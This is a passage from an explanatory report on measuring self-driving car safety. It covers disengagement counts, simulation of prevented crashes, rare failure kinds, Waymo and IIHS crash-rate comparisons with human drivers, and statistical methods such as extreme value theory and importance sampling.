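Miles already driven are also weaker evidence of safety when a company extends the car's operational design domain. Zhao and colleagues apply the calculation for updates to a move from one city to another, and the figures in the table stay the same. If the assessor is at most 10% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one, then in the worst case the assessor can have no confidence in the car's safety there, whatever its record in the old city.

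Miles driven on city streets could easily be poor evidence of how safe a car is on freeways. Even if a company stays in one place, its old miles can gradually become less useful as conditions change, for instance when the city rebuilds its junctions or electric scooters become popular.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

A supervised fleet's crash rate measures the car and the safety driver together, so many people have judged the automation by its disengagements, which are also much more common than crashes. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, examines company reports from California for 2014 to 2017. The reports listed 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents in 1.1 million miles, or about one disengagement every 210 miles and one accident every 27,000.

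Disengagements are a noisy measure of danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that safety drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation. At other times, neither the driver nor the car detects a danger, and they avoid a crash by luck.

Complacency in the safety driver also distorts the counts. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles, and its safety driver takes over in 95 of them. A later version gets into only 60, but the driver has come to trust it and takes over in 30. Disengagements have fallen by 68%, although dangerous situations have fallen by only 40%. The number of dangerous situations the driver misses has risen from 5 to 30.

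Counts of disengagements, the times a test driver takes over from the software, are an unreliable way to compare companies, because a company that tests on quiet streets may have almost none. Publishing the counts also gives companies a reason to reduce them, which they can do by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

California required companies to report disengagements every year from 2014, and the reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV. The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over. But the DMV later described it more broadly, as covering every deactivation, including routine ones, so companies may well have interpreted it in different ways.

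The state dropped these reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In its final statement of reasons, the California DMV says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures, meaning malfunctions or degradations that keep the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. For test cars with a driver, they report such a failure when it causes the driver to take over. The DMV also collects data on hard braking, vehicles that become immobilized, a wider range of collisions, and miles travelled, according to Automotive Fleet. Inside Global Tech explains that the exact requirements depend on the type of permit.

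The new reports should contain fewer trivial events, but they may also miss some serious ones. The Uber car in Tempe had no broken part, and its software worked as programmed but misjudged what it detected. If a safety driver had calmly steered around the pedestrian, there would have been no hard braking to report, and it is unclear whether a rule like this one would have required Uber to report a system failure.

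A mileage count can also mislead when failures are reported only as a total. An emergency braking system can fail by braking for nothing or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who doesn't know how many failures were of each type can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to allow for this cautiously.

### Replaying what the safety driver prevented

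Researchers try to estimate the automation's own crash rate with counterfactual simulation, which models what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The simulated contacts in Waymo's Phoenix study came from this method.

Schwall and colleagues gave Waymo's software the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before each disengagement, then let it drive a simulated car for the next few seconds. They checked whether this car would have crossed the paths that other road users actually took. Where it did, the other road users might have reacted to the car's different movements and avoided a collision. The researchers therefore replaced their recorded paths with a model of how a person avoids a collision, including response time and how hard they can brake or swerve. If the simulated car and the other road user still touched, the researchers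 counted a contact and estimated its severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

In simulation, 27 of the disengagements led to a contact. These were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been over 27,000 disengagements, or about a thousand or more for each one that prevented a contact. The cars also had 20 real contacts, but the study counts two of these as simulated because the simulated collision was worse than the real one. This gives 18 real and 29 simulated contacts, or one contact per 131,000 miles, which is more than twice the rate of real contacts with safety drivers.

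Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an air bag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight happened only in simulation. Eight events in about 6.2 million miles is one per 770,000 miles. Even if every simulation was right, the 95% interval runs from one per 390,000 miles to one per 1.8 million. The researchers expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries, but said the mileage was too small to draw conclusions about how often severe crashes would happen.

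The results depend on several assumptions, including that each road user would respond in a single fixed way, when real people vary. In one case, a vehicle approached the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, but an alert driver might have swerved.

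Assuming fixed human responses can also hide collisions. Suppose 1,000 of the disengagements would have led to a contact only if another driver had been looking away, and 2% of drivers are looking away at any moment. About 20 more contacts would be likely, but a model that assumes every driver is attentive would predict none of them. Schwall and colleagues suggest that future studies could account for a range of human responses by giving each outcome a probability, though this is more complicated.

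Waymo simulated each disengagement with the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, but the comparison would have been unfair because engineers had used these same disengagements to improve it. The results therefore describe Waymo's cars in 2019.

The simulations also ended after the first impact, so they left out cases where a collision pushes a car into another lane and a second vehicle hits it. Schwall and colleagues found that this omission rarely matters on similar roads, where the first impact was at least as severe as any later one in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles and 95% of fatal ones.

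Driverless miles provide a check on predicted contact rates. Waymo's cars had one contact in their 65,000 driverless miles, which is consistent with the predicted one per 131,000. But with only one event, the 95% interval for the rate runs from one per 12,000 miles to one per 2.6 million, so the result is also consistent with almost any other plausible prediction.

### Many rare kinds of failure

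Even a representative mileage count can mislead a company about how much it has fixed. Suppose a car fails once per million miles, and its failures are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds, so that each kind occurs once per billion miles. In 10 million miles of testing, the car will have about ten failures, nearly all of different kinds. If engineers fix ten kinds, 990 remain, and the failure rate falls by about 1%.

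The company would be making a serious mistake if it removed the ten failures from its record because it had fixed them. It would then appear to have driven 10 million miles without a failure, which would put the rate below 0.3 per million miles at 95% confidence, when the true rate is 0.99 per million.

Koopman has argued since at least 2018 that the value of test miles depends on how many kinds of dangerous surprise a car can meet. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise and the second faces 100,000. After a billion test miles, the first car has met each kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers have fixed them all. The second has met only about 1% of its kinds, so fixing those barely lowers how often it meets a dangerous surprise.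 The comparison assumes that every fix works.

| Kinds of failure | Miles between failures of one kind | Kinds seen in 1 billion miles | Miles per failure after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | Over 99.9% | 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |

Early testing can look deceptively good because a few kinds of failure are common, while Koopman expects a very large number to be rare, a pattern known as a heavy tail. Suppose half of a car's failures come from 10 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones. The first 100 million miles of testing and fixing would raise the distance between failures from 1 million miles to nearly 2 million. The next 900 million would add less than 2%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post with the abstract of Koopman's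 position paper, concludes that simply driving the cars and fixing each failure as it appears might never make them acceptably safe.

Ordinary things can combine in a great many ways. Koopman's later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop and then continue when the way is clear. In the other, the person is a road worker holding the sign, and the car should wait until the worker turns it round. A car could have encountered thousands of people, poles and stop signs in training and still get the second scene wrong.

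The argument depends on how heavy the tail is. In his 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after the term and gave no measurements. A fix may also remove more kinds of failure than the one that prompted it. If each fix also removed nine related kinds, the car with 100,000 kinds of failure would lose about 10% of its failures instead of 1%. But some fixes don't work. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

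A company can use its own records to estimate what share of future failures will be of a new kind. A reasonable estimate, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate, is the share of recorded failures whose kind has appeared only once. If nearly every recorded failure is the only one of its kind, most of the danger probably comes from failures nobody has seen yet. The result depends on how finely the engineers divide failures into kinds.

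Koopman and Wagner propose that a company release its cars once it has good reason to expect them to be safe, and then investigate every incident and near miss without waiting for crashes to accumulate. They don't expect the company to find every rare failure before release. Their approach can work if near misses are much more common than crashes and have the same causes. It also means that some members of the public will be on the road when a car meets a rare situation for the first time.

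### Faults shared by a whole fleet

The formulas treat crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for human drivers, because one person's lapse of attention is rarely related to another's. But cars that run the same software share its faults, so one bad update or one unusual event can affect all of them at once.

A power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights can affect many self-driving cars at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman says that it isn't enough for 98% of the cars to handle this correctly. In a fleet of 1,000, the other 20 would all be in trouble at the same time. They might all ask for remote assistance at once, and a company that had staffed its office for an ordinary day would leave some of them waiting in the road.

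When crashes share causes, a count of them contains less information than it seems to. With 100 independent crashes, the 95% margin of error on the crash rate is about 20%. If the crashes come in groups of five, each group with a common cause, only 20 events are independent and the margin grows to 44%. A company that knows the causes can correct for this by grouping crashes by cause before it calculates the margin.

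A shared fault that has not yet appeared is harder to allow for. As an extreme case, suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives round the clock and has a fault that would cause 72 deaths in a once-in-a-decade event, such as a major earthquake. Averaged over ten years, the fleet's death rate would equal that of human drivers. A fleet with that death rate should pass RAND's test of 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time. But 3,000 cars would finish the test in five months, and there is a 96% chance that the event would not happen in that time. Adding more cars would shorten the test and make the event even less likely to happen during it. For dangers of this kind, the number of years and cities matters more than the number of miles, and a company has to look for these dangers in other ways, such as simulations and emergency drills.

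## What hundreds of millions of driverless miles have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, a distance that would take RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars more than 12 years. Waymo runs about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). No other large operator publishes its driverless mileage, so nearly all the public evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo's fleet.

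### Waymo's own comparison with human drivers

Waymo regularly compares its driverless cars' crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its latest release, from September 2026, covers all driverless miles up to the end of June. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

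| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An air bag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

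The intervals in the table come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files under the Standing General Order. It classes a crash as an injury crash if anyone was allegedly hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles.

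That rule can exclude crashes that a Waymo car helped to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane because it wasn't qualified for freeways. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how an SUV trying to pass the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

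Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then raises the injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the right one for judging a fleet. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Electrek judges Tesla's robotaxis against a human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which seems to count crashes. Counting crashed vehicles instead would give about one per 300,000 miles.

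The count of three serious crashes may be slightly too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks it as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Waymo's figures for the end of 2025, at 170.7 million miles, also imply three serious crashes, so the count seems not to have risen over the next 100 million miles, when about 20 more would be expected at the benchmark rate. Missing police reports may explain part of that difference. With three more serious crashes, the reduction would be 90%.

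The improvement is much larger for some kinds of crash than for others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. In most of these, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an air bag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. Even a perfect self-driving car can do little to avoid being rear-ended while stopped at a red light.

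### The insurers' count

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo and human crashes by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human count, whereas Teoh and colleagues left that count unchanged and removed the Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported.

The study covers crashes through the end of 2024. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

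By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers judged each crash description. If they had counted all 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in the sample, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human one. Of the 64 they did count, they were sure that a person would have reported 25 and thought that a person might have reported the other 39. If they had counted only the 25, Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human one.

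The difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes they considered too slight. Across all companies, the federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the dismissed crashes. If the researchers had also counted that share of Waymo's dismissed crashes, its rate would still have been 44% lower than the human rate.

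The results differ a good deal between cities. The intervals in this table again allow only for chance in Waymo's count.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
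| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

The Austin result means almost nothing because it rests on two crashes. San Francisco's is harder to dismiss, but the human benchmark there is probably too low. It covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove almost entirely in the city. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also rose by 29% in 2024, which lowered the calculated human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues suspect that a data error or a change in state reporting caused the increase. If people drove no more in 2024 than in 2023, the human rate for 2024 was 2.6 crashes per million miles instead of 2.0.

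The human crash benchmark for Phoenix may be too high. Arizona's police reporting threshold was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its records include more minor human crashes. Estimated human mileage in Phoenix also fell by 18% in 2024.

The overall figure barely depends on how the cities are combined. Human drivers cover far more miles in Los Angeles than Waymo did, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there only changes the figure from 68% to 67%.

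Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, but the interval includes no difference. The study is too small to show whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. They had three such crashes, which is 19% above the human rate, and the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high.

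### Why the San Francisco benchmarks differ fivefold

Waymo puts the injury crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The size of any reduction calculated for driverless cars depends on this rate, so the reason for the difference matters.

Waymo's benchmark includes an adjustment for crashes that people don't report to the police. Nationally, an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, its San Francisco benchmark would be 4.56. The correction is reasonable because Waymo reports even minor alleged injuries to the government. But the share of unreported crashes may be different in San Francisco, and Waymo says it can't easily calculate how uncertain the estimate is.

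The remaining gap, between 4.56 and 1.27, is mostly due to location. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo starts from county figures and gives the most weight to the districts where its cars spend the most time, mainly dense ones with many crashes. It added this weighting in March 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study on Waymo's website, extends the method to the time of day and finds that people driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

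The weighted benchmark estimates how often humans would crash if they drove where Waymo's cars drive. An unweighted benchmark would compare a taxi in the centre of San Francisco partly with commuters in quiet suburbs. But the weighting relies on estimates of local mileage, and if these understate how much people drive in the centre, the human crash rate there comes out too high.

The two studies also count Waymo's injury crashes differently. Waymo counts every crash with an alleged injury and gets 0.67 per million miles in the Bay Area. Teoh and colleagues count only those that were police-reportable and get 0.31, though for a shorter period. Pairing one study's human rate with the other's Waymo rate gives a wide range of results.

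| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 6.71, Waymo's benchmark | 0.67 | 90% |
| 4.56, the same without unreported crashes | 0.67 | 85% |
| 1.27, IIHS | 0.31 | 76% |
| 1.87, IIHS with unreported crashes added | 0.67 | 64% |
| 1.27, IIHS | 0.67 | 47% |

The last row is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries that often go unreported for Waymo but not for human drivers, so it can serve as a lower limit on the reduction. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers under every combination, but the claim of a 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on Waymo's choice of benchmark.

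The result for serious crashes is less sensitive to this. More than half of the 58 expected serious crashes come from the San Francisco benchmark. If that benchmark were too high by a factor of 3.6, the ratio of 4.56 to 1.27, human drivers would be expected to have about 35 serious crashes, and Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer.

A company that sets its own benchmark can choose a flattering one, and Waymo has changed its method more than once. When it added the location weighting, it also began to include injuries of unknown severity in its own count. Later that year, Waymo (2025) explained how it accounted for the change in federal reporting rules. But Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash and a map of where its miles were driven, so outside researchers can redo the calculation with their own benchmark.

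### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small to show a clear difference. For a rough comparison, 4,895 human-driven vehicles in the IIHS data were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

This rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as two vehicles, which helps explain why the rate is about twice the national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. One crash can also involve more than one Waymo. In January 2026, a speeding car in Tempe ran a red light, hit another car and then struck two Waymos waiting at the light, according to the federal report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces in *NHTSA SGO crash report*. If one person had died, two Waymos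 would have counted as vehicles in a fatal crash.

By the end of June 2026, driverless Waymo cars had been involved in two known fatal crashes, each of which killed one person. The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and police arrested the Tesla's driver, according to the tracking site Humanoid Liability. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

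The second happened in Tempe at about 1:20 a.m. on 14 September 2025. An empty Waymo had slowed to 8 mph to turn right and was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing car struck him and drove on. These details come from Waymo's report to the government, which Platform Aeronaut reproduced. Boing Boing (2025) reported that police were searching for the driver who fled.

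Waymo's car does not appear to have been at fault in either crash. Both still belong in the comparison, because the human figure also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault. A fleet that matched the human rate, with six such crashes expected, would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six, so the difference favours Waymo but isn't statistically significant.

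The expected number of fatal crashes is also uncertain. Fatal crashes are more common on fast roads, and the human data include many surface roads with limits above 45 mph. None of the 64 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's cars happened on such roads. If human drivers on Waymo's routes would have been in only three fatal crashes, a count of two would be unremarkable.

The 95% fall in crashes with a serious injury or death does not mean that deaths have fallen by 95%. Waymo's figures for each city imply three such crashes, one in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco area, and the two fatal crashes are probably among them. For human drivers, only about one in ten such crashes would be fatal.

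Severe crashes have continued since June. In August, a pedestrian died in Dallas in a crash involving a Waymo. If the fleet kept up its pace through August, the expected number of vehicles in fatal crashes had risen to nearly seven, and the chance of seeing three or fewer was about 10%. In Los Angeles on 26 July, according to Waymo, a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart and then swerved into a Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) did not report whether the pedestrian survived.

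### Objections to the comparison

Many of Waymo's miles are driven with nobody in the car who could be injured. Puresource News cites an analysis by Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley in which about 44% of the miles from January 2024 to September 2025 were driven empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 police-reportable crashes involved an empty Waymo. About 19% of the crashes with an empty Waymo caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 45% of the crashes with people on board.

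But empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as the ones with passengers, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 81% to about 74%. Waymo also points out that its air bags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off air bags fell just as much as crashes with injuries.

Empty miles also add traffic, because a person's own car doesn't have to drive across town to pick them up. Dividing all of Waymo's injury crashes by only the 56% of its miles with a passenger gives 1.2 crashes per million miles, still 68% below Waymo's human benchmark. Waymo says that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the safety benefit. That understates the margin, since a Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced to cause as many injury crashes. But a robotaxi ride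 that replaces a walk or a bus trip may replace no human driving, in which case every mile adds some risk.

Waymo's cars mostly drive on slow streets. Nearly half of their police-reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes. Low speeds make crashes less severe, but slow city streets have more junctions, pedestrians and parked cars, so they may well have more crashes per mile. Neither study had human mileage by speed limit, so nobody can yet correct properly for the difference in roads.

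Both studies leave out freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas. The comparison is still fair, but it doesn't measure how safely Waymo's cars drive at 65 mph.

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a comparison with how people actually drive, but accept that comparing with how well people can drive is equally legitimate. Waymo would like to make the second comparison too, but nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If the bad drivers caused half of the human injury crashes while driving very few of the miles, Waymo's 82% reduction would fall to roughly 64% when measured against everyone else. The advantage would disappear only if the bad drivers caused about 82% of the crashes.

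Infobae reports a related criticism, that Waymo's new cars are being compared with old ones and that the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes. Emergency braking would therefore prevent about one-eighth of all crashes. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore seems to matter little, though Waymo took part in that study.

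Streetsblog NYC (2026) objects that Waymo hasn't made the cities where it operates safer. In San Francisco, injuries rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. In Phoenix, pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. These totals are a poor test of Waymo's cars, which drove about 7 million miles in Phoenix in the three years to the end of 2023, while people drove 75 billion. Even a fleet that never crashed would barely have changed the city's total. The totals do show that robotaxis have not yet made much difference to road safety as a whole, which is closer to Zipper's (2026) argument in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes.

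According to Infobae, Koopman warns that pages of combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down strange failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's figures also combine years of software versions, so if safety had recently worsened, the figures would be slow to show it. Waymo's cars drove about 37% of the miles in the first half of 2026.

The results also come only from Waymo, so they don't show that a Tesla or a Zoox is equally safe. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, but couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage in a usable form. Even for Waymo, reading every crash description by hand will soon be impractical, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the current data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

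### The fleet's pace and RAND's distances

Waymo's driverless total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, an average of about 50 million miles a quarter. RAND's hypothetical fleet would accumulate miles at one-ninth that rate. At Waymo's current pace, it would reach the distances calculated from RAND's rates for human drivers on these dates.

| What the test should show | Miles needed | When Waymo reaches that distance |
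|---|---|---|
| Injury rate 20% below the human one | 161 million | By the end of 2025 |
| Death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | July 2026, but after two deaths |
| Death rate below the human one, with at most two deaths | 578 million | About the start of 2028 |
| Death rate 50% below the human one | 1.8 billion | 2034 |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 2069 |
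| Death rate 20% below the human one | 13 billion | 2090 |

Waymo's driverless cars now cover enough miles to test whether they greatly reduce injuries. A fleet needs only about 8 million miles to show an improvement as large as 80%. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so they cover that distance in two weeks. The disputes about injuries are now about the benchmark, and more driving will not settle them.

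Whether the miles driven so far can show a reduction in deaths depends on how large the reduction is. RAND's rate counts people killed per mile, while the IIHS rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes and is twice as high. A test that allows two such crashes takes about 285 million miles with the IIHS rate, instead of 578 million with RAND's. Waymo's cars probably passed 285 million miles in late July 2026. But nobody chose this test until two crashes were already known, which makes a pass less convincing.

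The later dates would come much sooner if the fleet kept growing. If its pace doubled every year, it would reach 13 billion miles in under six years. But by then Waymo's cars would be driving several billion miles a year, so any fault they shared would affect far more people.

RAND's conclusion was about what a company can show before its cars go on sale, and Waymo's record does not contradict it. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has driven more than 99.9% of its driverless miles since then. By September 2020, its cars had covered 65,000 driverless miles there. Human drivers would have about 0.13 injury crashes over that distance, according to Waymo's own benchmark for Phoenix. Those miles therefore provided almost no evidence about injuries when the service opened, so the decision to open it had to rest on supervised driving, simulation and other evidence.

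## Ways to learn from fewer miles on public roads

A company whose cars have driven too few miles to have many serious crashes can study more frequent events, such as near misses, or simulate crashes. It can also plan its road tests to learn more from each mile. These methods use assumptions to make up for some of the missing miles, so their results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Near misses and extreme value theory

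A surrogate measure is a frequent event that researchers use to estimate the rate of a rare one. They often measure near misses by the time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by how fast that distance is shrinking. A car 20 metres behind a slower one and gaining on it by 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. In a crash, the time to collision falls to zero.

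Counting near misses doesn't by itself give a crash rate. One way to get from one to the other is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. An analyst picks a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and records how far below it each near miss falls. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which extreme observations pass a high threshold roughly follow a single family of curves:

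P(*Y* > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *Y* is how far a near miss falls below the threshold, *σ* is the scale of the curve, and *ξ* is its shape, which determines how quickly the probability falls for more extreme cases. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*). The analyst fits *σ* and *ξ* to the near misses, then sets *y* to 1.5 seconds, which corresponds to a time to collision of zero. The result is the probability that a near miss is a crash.

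The table uses an invented fleet that has 1,000 near misses in a million miles, with *σ* equal to 0.2 seconds.

| Shape (*ξ*) | Near misses that end in a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 | 270,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.8 million |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 billion |
| −0.2 | None | No crashes possible |

In the last row, the fitted curve ends at a time to collision of 0.5 seconds, so it puts the probability of a crash at zero. Small changes in the curve's shape can therefore greatly change the estimated crash rate. If the best estimate of *ξ* is zero, the 95% interval runs from roughly one crash per 460,000 miles to one per 7 million. That is wide, but counting crashes would give an even less precise estimate, because the fleet would average only about half a crash in a million miles.

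The calculation assumes that the curve continues unchanged from ordinary near misses to crashes. That is plausible when both have the same cause, such as braking slightly too late. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, and thousands of close calls with cars ahead are little help in estimating how often that happens. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this objection to disengagement counts, arguing that the link between "almost an accident" and an accident probably doesn't hold in the difficult, rare cases. They give no data, but the Tempe crash fits their argument. Near misses with pedestrians whom the software kept reclassifying would have been a useful warning if Uber had analysed them separately.

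The choice of measure also affects which events look dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the test car in their simulator. A car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end collisions. Time to collision also doesn't account for severity, so a car half a second from a crash gets the same score at walking pace as at 70 mph.

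### Making dangerous traffic more common

In a simulator with realistic traffic, nearly every run is uneventful. To estimate a probability *p* with a relative error of *ε*, ordinary random sampling needs about 1/(*pε*²) runs. For a one-in-a-million crash and an error of 20%, that is 25 million runs.

*Importance sampling* reduces this number. The tester makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator than they are on the road, then gives each crash a weight that corrects for this. The estimated crash probability is

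*P* = (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of runs and *xᵢ* is the traffic situation in run *i*. *I* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the situation is *p* in real traffic and *q* in the simulator.

Suppose one lane change in 100,000 is a dangerous cut-in, where another car moves in very close ahead. The automation crashes in 10% of these and never in an ordinary lane change, so the true crash probability is one in a million per lane change. The table shows what to expect from 10,000 simulated lane changes if dangerous cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on real roads.

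| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of dangerous cut-ins | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Dangerous cut-ins in 10,000 runs | 0.1 | 100 |
| Crashes | 0.01 | 10 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Estimate | Almost always zero | 10 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 1 in a million |

Ordinary sampling would take 10 million runs to produce ten crashes, so the method is 1,000 times faster here. But the tester has to know in advance which situations are dangerous. If the automation also crashes in one ordinary lane change per million, for a reason nobody has thought of, the true crash probability is twice as high. There is a 99% chance that none of the roughly 9,900 ordinary runs includes such a crash, and the estimate is then half the true value. In the remaining 1% of cases, a crash in an ordinary run counts about 1,000 times as much as each of the other crashes and makes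 the estimate roughly 50 times too high.

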